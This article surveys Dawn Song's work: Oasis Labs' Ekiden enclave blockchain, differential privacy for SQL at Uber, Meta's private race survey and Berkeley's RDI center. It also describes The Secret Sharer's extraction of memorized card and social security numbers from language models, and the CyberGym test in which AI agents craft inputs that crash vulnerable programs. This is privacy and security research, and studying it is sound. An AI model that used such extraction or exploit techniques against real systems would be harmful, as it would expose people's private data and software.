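# Oasis Labs and Dawn Song's research on AI security and responsible AI

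## How Oasis Labs grew out of Song's Berkeley research group

Dawn Song, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, founded Oasis Labs, a privacy-computing company, with several colleagues in 2018. The company aimed to let people and businesses compute on sensitive data, such as medical or financial records, without handing the data over. Its first platform ran smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep consistent. Song stayed on the Berkeley faculty. The company used some of her group's research, but much of that research was separate from the company's work.

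Song earned her first degree at Tsinghua University and her doctorate at Berkeley in 2002, then taught at Carnegie Mellon University until she returned to Berkeley in 2007. She first became known for her work in software security. A 2026 profile in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, highlights her 2005 paper on dynamic taint analysis, which labels data from untrusted sources and follows it through a running program to catch attacks. She won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2010 and later turned to machine learning and blockchains. In 2024 she co-founded Virtue AI, an AI security company. In June 2026, Axios reported in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* that she and two co-founders were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026) gave her title as vice president of AI research.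 By October, Meta was letting go of employees it had hired from the startup, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026).

### The company and the foundation

Oasis Labs came into public view on July 9, 2018, with $45 million in funding. De (2018) reported in *A16z Leads $45 Million Raise for Blockchain Startup Oasis Labs* that the money came from a private token pre-sale, in which investors paid in advance for tokens of a blockchain the company had yet to launch. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the sale through its a16z crypto fund, and SiliconANGLE's *Blockchain startup Oasis Labs raises $45M for ‘privacy-first’ cloud* (2018) reported more than 70 investors. Song became chief executive and Raymond Cheng became chief technology officer. Seedtable's directory entry *Dawn Song* also lists Noah Johnson, chief product officer, and Bobby Jaros, chief operating officer,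 as founders.

In its launch announcement, Oasis Labs (2018) said that two open-source projects had contributed to the foundation of its technology. One was a privacy tool for database queries that the company's leaders had developed with Uber. The other was Keystone, an effort with research groups at Berkeley and MIT to design open secure hardware.

A separate body, the Oasis Protocol Foundation, now supports the blockchain. *The Genesis of the Oasis Foundation*, an undated account by Oasis, describes the foundation as a not-for-profit independent of Oasis Labs. It says the foundation exists for the sake of decentralization, because a network that no single company controls needs someone else to coordinate it and hand out grants. It describes Oasis Labs as one of the network's earliest technical contributors, still working on a privacy product called Parcel and on projects for business clients.

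Whether Oasis Labs still operates is unclear. In October 2022, Fortune (2022) quoted Song as its founder on a plan with the credit bureau Equifax to build customer identity checks for cryptocurrency services. Later documents mostly concern the foundation. The network's privacy policy, Oasis (2024), names the foundation as the network's provider. A more recent strategy update, Oasis' *New Chapter*, places the project's origin at Berkeley in 2018 and announces a turn toward in-house financial applications, but mentions neither Song nor Oasis Labs. Craft's *Oasis Labs*, a business directory entry, marks the company as active but lists the 2018 management team, so it may be years out of date. Song's present role is also unclear. The June 2026 profile by 机器之心 calls her the founder of Oasis Labs, which would be true whether or not she still works there.

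### The responsible data economy

The company hoped to bring about what Song calls the responsible data economy. In *Taking Responsibility for Data*, she starts from the growing collection of sensitive data about almost every part of people's lives and the data's importance to AI and the wider economy. Her proposal rests on three principles: protect people's privacy and their rights over their data, give users a fair share of the value, and put the data to the use that benefits society most.

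These goals conflict. Locking medical records away protects privacy but prevents anyone from learning from them. In a 2018 interview for Data Center Knowledge's *Startup Oasis Labs Raises $45M for Cloud Platform on Blockchain Architecture*, Song complained that users were losing control of their data while much of it sat unused, out of reach of researchers who might find better treatments. She proposed a smart contract that would train a model on patients' records and enforce the terms on which patients shared them. In CFI.co's *Dawn of a New Age in Data Control* (2022), she said she wanted users to keep control of their data and "get revenue from it".

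To meet all of these aims, a system must compute on data that its operator cannot read and publish results that do not reveal that data. Oasis Labs used enclaves for the computation and differential privacy for the results.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and for any set S of possible outputs,

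Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

The designer chooses the number ε (epsilon). At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on any individual, which makes it useless. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11; at ε = 1, the limit is about 2.72. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. One patient changes the count by at most one, so the hospital can meet the definition by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which is enough to hide any single patient but small relative to a count in the thousands.

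Repeated questions weaken privacy because the fresh noise added to each answer averages out over many answers. The privacy losses add up, so two answers at ε = 0.1 give a combined guarantee of only ε = 0.2. A privacy budget caps that running total. With a budget of 1, the hospital can answer ten questions at ε = 0.1 and must then refuse. The system therefore needs a reliable record of how much of the budget it has used.

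### How Ekiden works

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before writing it to main memory, so neither the operating system nor the machine's owner can read it. An enclave can also issue an attestation, a signature made with a key that only the hardware holds, which proves to outsiders that a particular program produced a particular output. But the owner can still switch the machine off, delay its messages, or lose its data.

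Blockchains have roughly the opposite strengths. They preserve data reliably, but everyone can read it, and the computers that maintain a chain such as Ethereum all repeat every computation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Ekiden*, give a sense of the cost: in August 2017, adding two numbers a million times in an Ethereum contract cost $26.55, about eight orders of magnitude more than on Amazon's cloud. Their system, Ekiden, combines the two technologies. "Compute nodes" run contracts inside enclaves, away from the blockchain, while "consensus nodes" maintain the chain and need no special hardware. A request goes through these steps:

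1. The user encrypts an input with the contract's public key and sends it to a compute node.
2. The compute node fetches the contract's code and its encrypted state (everything the contract remembers) from the blockchain, and loads them into an enclave with the input.
3. The enclave obtains decryption keys from a committee of key-managing nodes, decrypts the state and the input, and runs the contract.
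4. The enclave encrypts the new state and signs an attestation. Intel's attestation service confirms that the signature is genuine.
5. The consensus nodes check this proof, without repeating the computation, and store the encrypted new state. Only then can the user read the output.

The order in the last step matters because of an attack on the privacy budget, which is 1 in the hospital's contract. The owner of a compute node keeps a copy of the encrypted state from before the first question. After ten answers use up the budget, the owner restarts the enclave and supplies the old copy. The enclave decrypts this state, which is genuine but records an untouched budget. The enclave has no reliable clock and can't detect that the state is stale, so it answers ten more questions. If the owner repeats this until there are 10,000 answers, their average is off by only about 0.14, which is accurate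 enough to expose a single patient.

Ekiden prevents this by letting the user read an answer only after the blockchain has recorded the new state, which Cheng and colleagues call atomic delivery. The enclave first gives the user the encrypted answer and keeps the key. It then sends the blockchain the new state, including the reduced budget, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the state it started from. If that hash does not match the latest state on the chain, the consensus nodes reject the update. The enclave releases the key only after it receives proof that the chain has accepted the update, so any answer computed by a rewound enclave stays encrypted.

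An attacker might instead show the enclave a forged blockchain. On a chain with a fixed set of known operators, the enclave can require signatures from enough of them. On a chain like Bitcoin's, where anyone can add blocks by using computing power, the enclave sets a deadline for the proof that is too short for an attacker to build a false chain alone. In the paper's example, an attacker with a quarter of the network's computing power would need about 2^112 hash computations to forge an 80-block proof. The enclave would wrongly reject a valid proof about once in half a million attempts.

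The prototype ran a simple token contract with 600 times the throughput of Ethereum's main network, 1/400 of the latency and 1/1,000 of the cost. The comparison somewhat favors Ekiden, because Cheng and colleagues ran it on four consensus nodes and one compute node but compared it with the public Ethereum network's reported rates from March 2018. They acknowledge that part of the speed came from Tendermint, the faster blockchain software Ekiden ran on. But much of the gain comes from Ekiden's design, in which one enclave does work that Ethereum repeats on every node.

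The machine-learning applications come closer to what Song wanted from the company. One contract learned to score credit from financial records, and another to predict heart disease from medical records, both using public research data sets. Each added noise during training for differential privacy. Because the enclave has access to all the records, it can add the noise once, centrally, which reduces accuracy less than having each person add noise to their own data before sending it. The team also deployed a contract that predicted temperatures in several Berkeley buildings from sensor readings taken every 20 seconds. Cheng and colleagues had no comparable Ethereum contracts, so the headline ratios do not apply to these applications.

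### The objection that enclaves leak

All of this assumes that enclaves keep data secret, but researchers had already shown ways around them when the paper appeared. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from what can be observed outside the enclave, such as a computation's timing or pattern of memory use. Cheng and colleagues concede that no complete and practical defense may exist, and leave most of the protection to whoever writes each contract. They focus on limiting the damage, assuming that an attacker can read a small fraction of the enclaves. They split each contract's long-term key among the committee so that a few members cannot reconstruct it, replace working keys regularly, and cap how many keys any one compute node can request. These measures keep one broken enclave from exposing the whole network, but do little to protect the data inside that enclave.

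In the autumn of 2025, two physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, made the problem worse by using hardware attached to a computer's memory to defeat Intel's and AMD's protections. Oasis replied in *Oasis Unaffected by TEE Vulnerabilities* that its key manager and its confidential contract platform, Sapphire, ran on an older version of Intel's enclaves, SGX v1, whose different memory encryption the attacks did not break. It added that stolen hardware keys would not be enough to gain access. Joining the key committee requires approval through the network's governance, and Sapphire's operators must be validators with at least 5 million of the network's ROSE tokens staked. Working keys also change regularly, and the network erases the old ones.

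A third attack, TEE.fail, soon extended the method to newer memory. The reply from Oasis does not cover it. The processors listed in Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) are recent server models rather than the older design that Oasis described. Intel says it does not promise that its enclaves will stop physical attacks of this kind. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, answered that physical access is the threat enclaves are supposed to address. For a blockchain, Schneier's argument is stronger, because the person with physical access is often the operator whom the enclave is meant to keep out. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, likewise concludes that a valid attestation no longer implies that a machine is untampered.

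Oasis's defense is plausible, but it comes from an interested party and gives up some of Ekiden's openness. In the paper's design, anyone with suitable hardware could run a compute node, but by 2025 Oasis was relying partly on control over who runs the machines. Cheng and colleagues had anticipated this trade-off, expecting fewer compromised enclaves where reputable organizations host the nodes than in an open network.

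### The people on the paper

*Ekiden* has nine authors, six of whom list Oasis Labs as an affiliation. Cheng, Johnson, Song, Warren He and Nicholas Hynes also list UC Berkeley, while Jernej Kos lists only the company. The other three worked at Cornell Tech and the University of Illinois. According to the acknowledgments, the work had support from Intel and grants from the National Science Foundation and the US defense research agency DARPA, among others. Seedtable gives Ekiden, slightly misspelled, as the name of the company's smart contract platform. Most of the authors belonged to both the university and the company, so the work did not simply pass from one to the other.

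In 2017 Johnson wrote a paper with Joseph Near and Song on differential privacy for database queries, the problem the Uber tool addressed. He then became Oasis Labs' chief product officer. Cheng, the first author of the Ekiden paper, became the company's chief technology officer. Warren He had worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misjudge them. The Ekiden paper lists Hynes under both Berkeley and Oasis Labs, but it doesn't show what he did before the company, or where Hynes, Warren He and Cheng went after it.

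Kos had also worked on adversarial examples, and he co-authored *The Secret Sharer*, a study of how language models memorize private data. His entry in the Slovenian research register, SICRIS's *Jernej Kos*, records a doctorate, lists his field as computer science, and shows no affiliation with a research organization. He stayed connected with Oasis after the paper, and the foundation's history quotes him arguing that, without enforceable property rights in data, anyone can profit from it and return nothing to its owners.

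## The Secret Sharer and the company's privacy products

A language model can retain a rare piece of its training text, such as a credit card number, even though the number doesn't help it predict other text. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) call this unintended memorization in *The Secret Sharer* and offer a way to measure it. Song and Kos were co-authors, but the paper lists Song under Berkeley and Kos under the National University of Singapore, and no author gives Oasis Labs as an affiliation. The connection to the company came later, when Song used the study's results to explain why a privacy product has to protect what it releases as well as what it stores.

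### Measuring memorization

A fair test of whether a model has memorized a secret compares the secret's probability with the probabilities of alternatives that are just as unnatural. The secret's probability alone is a poor measure, because any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to four random words, whichever it was trained on.

Carlini and colleagues create those alternatives by design. They pick a fixed form, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, draw the digits at random, and add the resulting sentence to the training data. They call this planted sentence a canary. After training, they rank it among all sequences of the same form, starting with the one the model finds most likely. Because the digits are random, a model that has not memorized them has no reason to prefer them to any others. Exposure turns the rank into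 a score in bits:

exposure = log2(number of possible sequences) − log2(rank)

In the paper's example, the canary was "The random number is 281265017". Nine digits allow 10^9 sequences, and the canary ranked first, so its exposure was about 29.9 bits, the maximum. Its exposure would have been about 19.9 bits at rank 1,000 and 1 bit halfway down the list, which is typical for a number that wasn't in the training data. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The model assigned the canary about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

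Even a secret with the top rank may not appear in the model's suggestions. In this example, the model's most likely first digit was 0, but the canary starts with 2, so a user who accepted the most likely suggestion each time would never see the canary. Someone who could query the model's probabilities many times could still find it.

Ranking a billion sequences is feasible, but ranking all 10^16 possible card numbers is not. For large spaces, the researchers score a sample, fit a curve to the scores, and estimate how many sequences would rank above the canary. Exposure estimated this way has no upper limit, so some results exceed 29.9. To test whether exposure predicts recovery, they trained models that had memorized a canary to different degrees and tried to recover it from each. They always succeeded when exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

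### What the models retained

The first experiment used a small model that predicts text one character at a time. The researchers trained it on the Penn Treebank, a 5 MB collection of financial news, after adding one sentence that contained a social security number. When they typed the start of that sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest of the number.

The model had not simply stored the whole text. Its roughly 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB, and the news text compresses to 1.7 MB, so in principle the text could have fit. But in a related test with a planted number, the researchers cut each parameter to a quarter of its size, leaving about 0.6 MB. Accuracy barely changed, and they could still recover the number.

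Planted sentences might behave differently from real secrets, so Carlini and colleagues also tested the Enron emails, several hundred thousand messages that a US regulator released while investigating the energy company. They trained a separate model on the mail of each person who had sent at least one credit card or social security number. They recovered three of the ten secrets, two credit card numbers and one social security number.

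The other seven had exposures from 10 to 36 bits. A card number at 36 bits ranks roughly 150,000th out of 10^16, so an attacker would have a short list to try. A social security number at 10 bits has about a million candidates ahead of it. That rank is well above chance, but the paper's description of all ten as "heavily memorized" seems too strong for the lowest scores. The researchers also knew the form of each secret and could read the model's probability for any candidate. Outsiders often lack these advantages, and many products return only the most likely text.

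Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in Gmail, memorized much less. The researchers planted canaries of five or seven words, each between 1 and 10,000 times, and trained the full model on a billion sequences. They could not measure any memorization of the rarest canaries. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only 10, far too low for recovery. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference, because the small models were trained repeatedly on the same few megabytes, while Smart Compose was trained on each canary much less often. Carlini and colleagues describe using such results to limit how much the model learns from any small group of users.

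Repetition mattered in the other tests too. A translation model trained on 100,000 English-Vietnamese sentence pairs fully memorized a number that appeared four times. Among models trained on Wikipedia text, those with similar accuracy varied widely in how much they memorized, depending on the details of training, so a developer could use the test to choose the one that memorized least.

### Which defenses worked

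A model can memorize a canary before it has been trained for too long. Past a certain point, a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text, and developers often stop training there. Carlini and colleagues tested whether stopping early prevents memorization, using 5% of the news data. The model did best on unseen text after ten passes through the data, but exposure also peaked then, so stopping at the point of best accuracy would not have kept the model from memorizing the canary. In another run, exposure had reached 3 bits after one pass and 8 after three.

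Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did no better. The researchers trained ten models at each of several dropout rates. Rates up to 20% preserved accuracy but did not significantly reduce memorization, and rates above 30% made the models less accurate. Penalizing large weights had no effect on exposure either. Removing secrets from the data before training is sensible, but filters miss secrets with typos or unfamiliar formats, and an automatic filter the researchers built missed some.

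Differentially private training did work. It limits how much any single example can change the model at each step, then adds random noise to the update. The results below come from the news model with one planted canary. A lower test loss means better predictions on new text.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 10^9 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
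| Private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

The researchers could recover the canary only from the model trained without differential privacy. Private training was 10 to 100 times slower, and at ε = 0.65 it raised the loss by 44%.

At ε = 10^9, the privacy guarantee is too loose to be useful in practice, yet the attack found almost no trace of the canary, and the loss rose by only about 8%. A little noise may be enough to stop this kind of attack. But this result comes from one canary in one small model, and a better attack might find more. A small ε gives a guarantee that holds against any attack.

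The exposure scores do not carry over to today's much larger language models. In these experiments, bigger networks tended to memorize more, while Smart Compose's huge training set diluted each canary's influence, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger. Song and Carlini later helped test a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and recovered hundreds of passages of its training text word for word.

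### From the Enron emails to PrivateSQL

In a 2022 conference interview for the SuperDataScience Podcast, Song described how an attacker could recover card and social security numbers from a model trained on the Enron emails. She used the example to show why results need their own protection, and called differential privacy the gold standard for providing it. She then discussed PrivateSQL, a product Oasis Labs was commercializing at the time.

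SQL is the standard language for querying databases. PrivateSQL sits between a company's analysts and its database. When an analyst sends a query, the software rewrites it to include differential privacy, the database runs the new version, and the analyst receives a noisy answer. Neither the database nor the analyst's way of working has to change. (Other researchers built a separate academic system that is also called PrivateSQL.)

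Song said that the product began as research in her Berkeley group, motivated by a collaboration with Uber. Uber's trip records were useful for planning but revealed where its customers went, and the company had fired employees for looking people up. Opening the data risked further abuse, but locking it away would have meant losing its value.

### The work with Uber

Johnson, Near and Song (2017) present the research behind the collaboration in *Towards Practical Differential Privacy for SQL Queries*. All three were at Berkeley, and Near identifies himself in *Differential Privacy at Scale* (2018) as a postdoctoral researcher in Song's group.

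The researchers began with 8.1 million queries that Uber employees had run between March 2013 and August 2016. The queries ran on more than six kinds of database, which ruled out any method that needed a specialized database. Joins, which match rows in one table with rows in another, appeared in 62.1% of the queries.

Differential privacy is hard to apply to queries that join tables. A little noise hides one patient in a hospital's count, but a query might join a table of drivers with a table of trips and count the matches. If the busiest driver has made 10,000 trips, changing that driver's single row can change the count by 10,000, and the noise must be large enough to hide that change. The largest possible change is called the query's sensitivity. Finding it exactly would require rerunning the query on every database that differs from the real one by one row. Johnson and colleagues estimate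 that this would take more than a billion reruns for each query at Uber.

Their solution, elastic sensitivity, is an upper bound computed from only the text of the query and a few stored numbers. For each column used to join tables, the system records how often the most common value occurs. In the example, a driver's ID occurs once in the driver table and at most 10,000 times in the trip table, so the bound is the larger number, 10,000. Further joins multiply the bound. In one of the paper's examples, a query counts triangles in a network by joining a table to itself twice. The most common value occurs only 65 times, but the bound is 8,711.

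One problem remains. The bound depends on private data, so the amount of noise could itself reveal something. FLEX, the system that Johnson and colleagues built around elastic sensitivity, therefore also works out what the bound would be if k rows of the database were different. It discounts the more distant cases and takes the largest result:

S = max over k of e^(−βk) · (bound at distance k), where β = ε / (2 ln(2/δ))

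Here δ is a small number that slightly loosens the definition of differential privacy. FLEX then adds Laplace noise with scale 2S/ε to the answer. In the driver example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−8, S stays at 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 283,000. Noise that large would make a count of a few thousand trips useless but hardly affect a count of 30 million.

Public information can greatly reduce the noise. Anyone can look up the list of cities where Uber operates, so only the trips need protection when a query matches trips with cities. Each trip matches one city, so the bound falls to 1.

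Johnson and colleagues tested FLEX on 9,862 counting queries from October 2016 and could calculate the bound for 76% of them. This added about 12 milliseconds per query, an overhead of 0.03% on an average query time of 42.4 seconds. At ε = 0.1, about half of the queries that covered at least 100 trips had a median error below 1%. Some of the others had large errors. In a sample of 50 of these, 72% covered small groups and 8% covered individuals. Differential privacy is supposed to blur the answers to such queries.

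FLEX covered less of Uber's work than these figures suggest, because only about a third of the original 8.1 million queries asked purely for statistics. The rest returned at least some raw data, which FLEX does not protect.

FLEX protects individual rows rather than whole people, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. For a rider with 200 trips, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per row could weaken to ε = 20 for the person. FLEX also lets whoever runs it set the privacy budget.

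### From research code to a product

It is uncertain how widely Uber used the system. The 2017 paper says that Uber had recently adopted the approach for internal analytics. Johnson, Near and Song's project page, *Differential Privacy for SQL Queries*, says only that Uber was deploying elastic sensitivity and parts of FLEX. Uber's announcement, reposted by The Living Library as *Uber Releases Open Source Project for Differential Privacy*, says that Uber chose the system because the company could not replace its many databases.

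Uber released the code under its own name, but the documentation, Uber's *sql-differential-privacy* (2017), lists Johnson and Near as the developers and gives their Berkeley email addresses. Its instructions call for noise with scale S/ε, half of what the paper's proof requires, so users who followed them would get the guarantee for 2ε instead of ε. This may only be a mistake in the documentation. Uber has since archived the project and marked it as unmaintained, and the last change dates from December 2019.

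PrivateSQL descends more directly from this code than from FLEX. FLEX ran the query unchanged and added noise to its result, while the released code rewrote the query to include the noise. The documentation calls the rewritten query an "intrinsically private query", a phrase Song also used for PrivateSQL in 2022. In between, the researchers developed the idea into Chorus, a framework that divides the work between the privacy method and an ordinary database, and deployed it at Uber.

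Johnson also links the two projects. According to Song, the idea went from her Berkeley group to the company, and Uber supplied the practical problem. It is unclear whether PrivateSQL reused any of the original code.

Song told the SuperDataScience Podcast that Oasis Labs was running PrivateSQL pilots with BMW and with hospitals, and that she hoped to offer it on Google's and Amazon's cloud services. She gave no results from the pilots. She also said that analysts would not need to know anything about differential privacy. They may not need to in order to write a query, but the Uber tests suggest that they need some understanding of it to interpret the answer, since a number for a small town, for example, may be mostly noise.

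### Why private queries do not prevent memorization

The Enron result shows why a computation's output needs protection, but PrivateSQL would not have prevented it. PrivateSQL protects the answers to statistical queries, such as the number of customers in a city, whereas a language model learns from the messages themselves. If a company made every analyst query its data through PrivateSQL but trained a model on the same customers' emails, the model could still reveal their card numbers. To prevent that, the company would have to add the noise during training, as Carlini and colleagues did.

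Song was interested in that problem while she ran the company. In TWIML AI's *AI and the Responsible Data Economy with Dawn Song*, an interview with her as chief executive of Oasis Labs, she discussed how to protect the data in language models such as GPT-3. But neither interview describes private training of language models as something Oasis Labs sold. The company's closest known work is the private training in Ekiden's credit and heart-disease contracts.

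## The Meta fairness test and the Berkeley RDI center

In 2022, Oasis Labs helped Meta build a way to test whether Instagram treats people of different races alike. An analyst checking whether a ranking model shows one group's posts less often, for example, has to know which users belong to that group. Meta did not ask users their race, and many had reasons not to share it with the company. Axios' *Meta to study race of Instagram users* (2022) mentions allegations that Meta had allowed digital redlining, the exclusion of people from offers such as housing ads because of their race.

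Meta had promised to look into the problem after an outside civil rights audit. *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021) announced two methods. The first estimates the racial makeup of a group of users from their surnames and ZIP codes, using census statistics. The second asks people directly, in a survey whose individual answers Meta never sees. Meta published a technical paper on both methods, *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021). Song is not one of its five authors. Oasis Labs helped develop the survey method, which Meta launched in July 2022.

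### How the test works

Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes these steps:

1. Instagram shows some of its US users a notice about the survey. Anyone who taps it goes to the polling company YouGov under a new random identifier. Meta keeps the list that matches identifiers to accounts.
2. YouGov asks for the person's race or ethnicity and files the answer under the identifier. It does not know whose account it is.
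3. YouGov splits each answer into shares and distributes them among Oasis Labs, Northeastern University, Texas Southern University and the University of Central Florida.
4. Meta calculates a number for each respondent, such as a model's score. It encrypts the scores, sends them to the four organizations under the same identifiers, and names the group it wants to examine.
5. The four organizations combine the encrypted scores with their shares, add random noise, and return an encrypted total.
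6. Meta decrypts the total, which is the sum of the scores for that group plus the noise.

In an invented example, 1 means that a person belongs to the group, 0 means that they do not, and sums keep only their last two digits (arithmetic modulo 100). YouGov splits Ana's answer, 1, into four shares. It draws 37, 81 and 50 at random, then picks 33 as the last share because the four add up to 201, which leaves 1. Someone who holds three of the shares learns nothing about her answer, since the fourth could be any number from 0 to 99.

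The organizations can still calculate with the shares. Ben's answer is 0, which YouGov splits into 12, 64, 95 and 29. The model gives Ana a score of 5 and Ben a score of 3. Each organization multiplies the scores by its own shares and adds the results:

| Organization | Ana's share | Ben's share | 5 × Ana's + 3 × Ben's | Last two digits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oasis Labs | 37 | 12 | 221 | 21 |
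| Northeastern | 81 | 64 | 597 | 97 |
| Texas Southern | 50 | 95 | 535 | 35 |
| Central Florida | 33 | 29 | 252 | 52 |

The last column adds up to 205, which leaves 5. That is the total score of the group, whose only member here is Ana, and no organization has learned who is in it. To compare groups of different sizes, Meta would need averages. It could get the size of each group by running the same calculation with a score of 1 for everyone.

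### What each technique contributes

The splitting and joint calculation are a form of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. *Blind Justice* (2018) had already proposed using it for fairness tests, with users splitting sensitive details such as race between a company and a regulator. Song claimed that nobody had used such techniques in practice at the scale of the Meta project.

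In the example, the four organizations can see the scores, but Meta wanted to keep those private too, which homomorphic encryption makes possible. With ordinary encryption, a number must be decrypted before anyone can compute with it. An additively homomorphic scheme lets anyone turn the encryptions of x and y into an encryption of x + y without the key. Adding 37 copies of an encrypted score gives an encryption of 37 times that score, so an organization can multiply a score by its share without seeing the score.

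Fully homomorphic encryption, which also allows encrypted numbers to be multiplied, could in principle do the whole computation on one server. Song told the SuperDataScience Podcast that it was still too slow for so many users. Multiparty computation needs less computation, but it works only if an attacker cannot compromise too many of the parties.

Encryption prevents the organizations from checking what Meta sends them. If Meta gave one user a score of a million and everyone else a score of at most 1, the total would show whether that user belonged to the group. A range proof prevents this by proving that a hidden number lies between two limits without revealing the number. Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI* lists range proofs among the system's components, and Song said they confirm that the data falls within a valid range.

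Even within the limits, Meta could give one user a score of 1 and everyone else 0, and the total would be that user's answer. The noise, which provides differential privacy, is meant to hide that answer. The amount of noise needed depends on the largest score allowed, so the privacy guarantee relies on the range proofs. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, as in the hospital example, the typical error is about 0.3% for a group of 10,000 people with an average score of 0.5, but about 28% for a group of 100.

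Meta does not give the value of ε in its announcement or say how many questions its analysts may ask about the same people. It does say that an internal committee must approve each analysis. This approval is a weaker safeguard than a fixed privacy budget because it depends on Meta's own judgment.

### Who has to be trusted

The four organizations must add the noise as agreed and must not pool their shares. If even one refuses to pool, the others cannot reconstruct any answers. If all four pooled their shares, they would see the answers but not the names, which only Meta can look up.

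The weakest point is earlier in the process, when YouGov holds the original answers for up to 30 days under identifiers that Meta can match to accounts. During that time, YouGov and Meta could together link answers to people without the other four organizations. Instagram (2022) told users that neither it nor its partners could make that link. This is true of each of them alone, but for the first month it depends on YouGov and Meta not exchanging files. The other four organizations keep their shares for longer and delete them on request.

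Oasis Labs both helped design the system and held one of the shares. This is less of a concern because the company could not have recovered any answers without the participating universities.

The cryptography does not make the respondents representative. People who distrust Meta are probably less likely to answer, and their experiences may also differ the most. Jahangirirad, Kyi and Biega (2026), who surveyed 833 people in Europe about similar systems, point out that such monitoring works only if people are willing to share their data.

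Meta does not appear to have published findings from the test. In a progress report six months after the launch, Meta (2023) describes the method but does not say whether Instagram treated any group differently. Meta also reports that it was building the simpler surname method into a system to make the audience for housing ads more representative. The survey project shows that the technique could run outside a laboratory, but not that it made Instagram fairer.

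Other companies have since taken a similar approach. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the race and ethnicity of LinkedIn's US members, also using secure two-party computation, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy.

### From the Meta project to CoLink

Song told the SuperDataScience Podcast that designing the algorithm for the Meta project took a fairly small part of the time, and that most of the work was building a production system that several separate institutions could run together, which took many months. This led her to start a platform for what she calls decentralized data science, as a research project at the Berkeley Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence (RDI). The idea came from the company's work and became university research, whereas PrivateSQL had moved from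 Song's research group to the company.

The platform is called CoLearn and is built on a technology called CoLink. Programmers use CoLink to describe a calculation among several participants, each with private data. The software then provides functions that the Meta team had to build for itself, such as storing data on different servers and passing messages between them. In ordinary distributed computing, by contrast, one owner usually controls all the machines and can assume that they cooperate. The developers have released a CoLink toolkit for Python.

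Song estimated that the platform would have cut the engineering for the Meta project from many months to one or two weeks. CoLearn advertises a reduction "from months to seconds", which is hard to believe for any project that needs agreements between institutions. Neither figure comes from a test. Song also said the team was adding PrivateSQL's techniques to the platform, so the company's work was going back into a university project.

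### The Berkeley center

RDI is a campus-wide center that Song directs with Christine Parlour, who works on finance. It existed by February 2022, when the Algorand Foundation (2022), which supports the Algorand blockchain, announced that it would fund the center's courses on blockchains and decentralized finance. Decentralized finance replaces banks and exchanges with smart contracts. In her podcast interview later that year, Song still called the center new and described its field as Web3, a loose term for internet services built on blockchains.

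The center's stated mission is to advance decentralization and "decentralized intelligence" and to support a responsible digital economy, a phrase similar to the responsible data economy that Oasis Labs promoted. Song argued that systems are more secure when they do not depend on trusting one central party. She also expected people to have AI assistants that acted for them, and wanted users rather than large technology companies to control those assistants. The center's plans therefore included AI agents from early on, although blockchains came first. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps.

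No available record shows that Oasis Labs or the foundation has sponsored the center, although Oasis and the center share a founder and have similar aims. The nearest documented link is with a student group, Blockchain at Berkeley, which joined the Oasis network through the foundation's university program, according to Modern Consensus' *Top universities join Oasis network*. Kos, who co-authored *Ekiden* and *The Secret Sharer*, spoke for the foundation.

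Over the next few years, the center's focus shifted toward AI. In 2023 it began holding yearly summits on decentralization and AI, the first of which drew more than 1,000 people. In the fall of 2024, Song taught a Berkeley course on agents built from large language models, with a free online version. The invitation to the next summit, Berkeley RDI's *The 3rd Annual Summit on Decentralization and AI* (2025), still gave the original mission and a count of 18 Berkeley faculty members. But the center's newsletter is now *Agentic AI Weekly*, which has more than 62,000 subscribers.

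### CyberGym

Much of the newer research examines how well AI agents can attack and defend software. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *CyberGym*, a test based on 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. All six authors, including Song, list Berkeley as their affiliation, and none lists Oasis Labs. Developers of several leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, have used the test in their safety evaluations.

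The agent receives a short description of a vulnerability and the program's code from before the fix. It must write an input, called a proof of concept, that makes the program fail in the way described. The typical project has about 390,000 lines of code, and human experts need around five hours for a comparable task.

In one example, according to the description, an image-reading function mishandled a certain block of data if it was shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the code for the function, found a sample image in the right format, and made a version with a block that was too short. This had no effect, but when the agent added one more byte, the program crashed.

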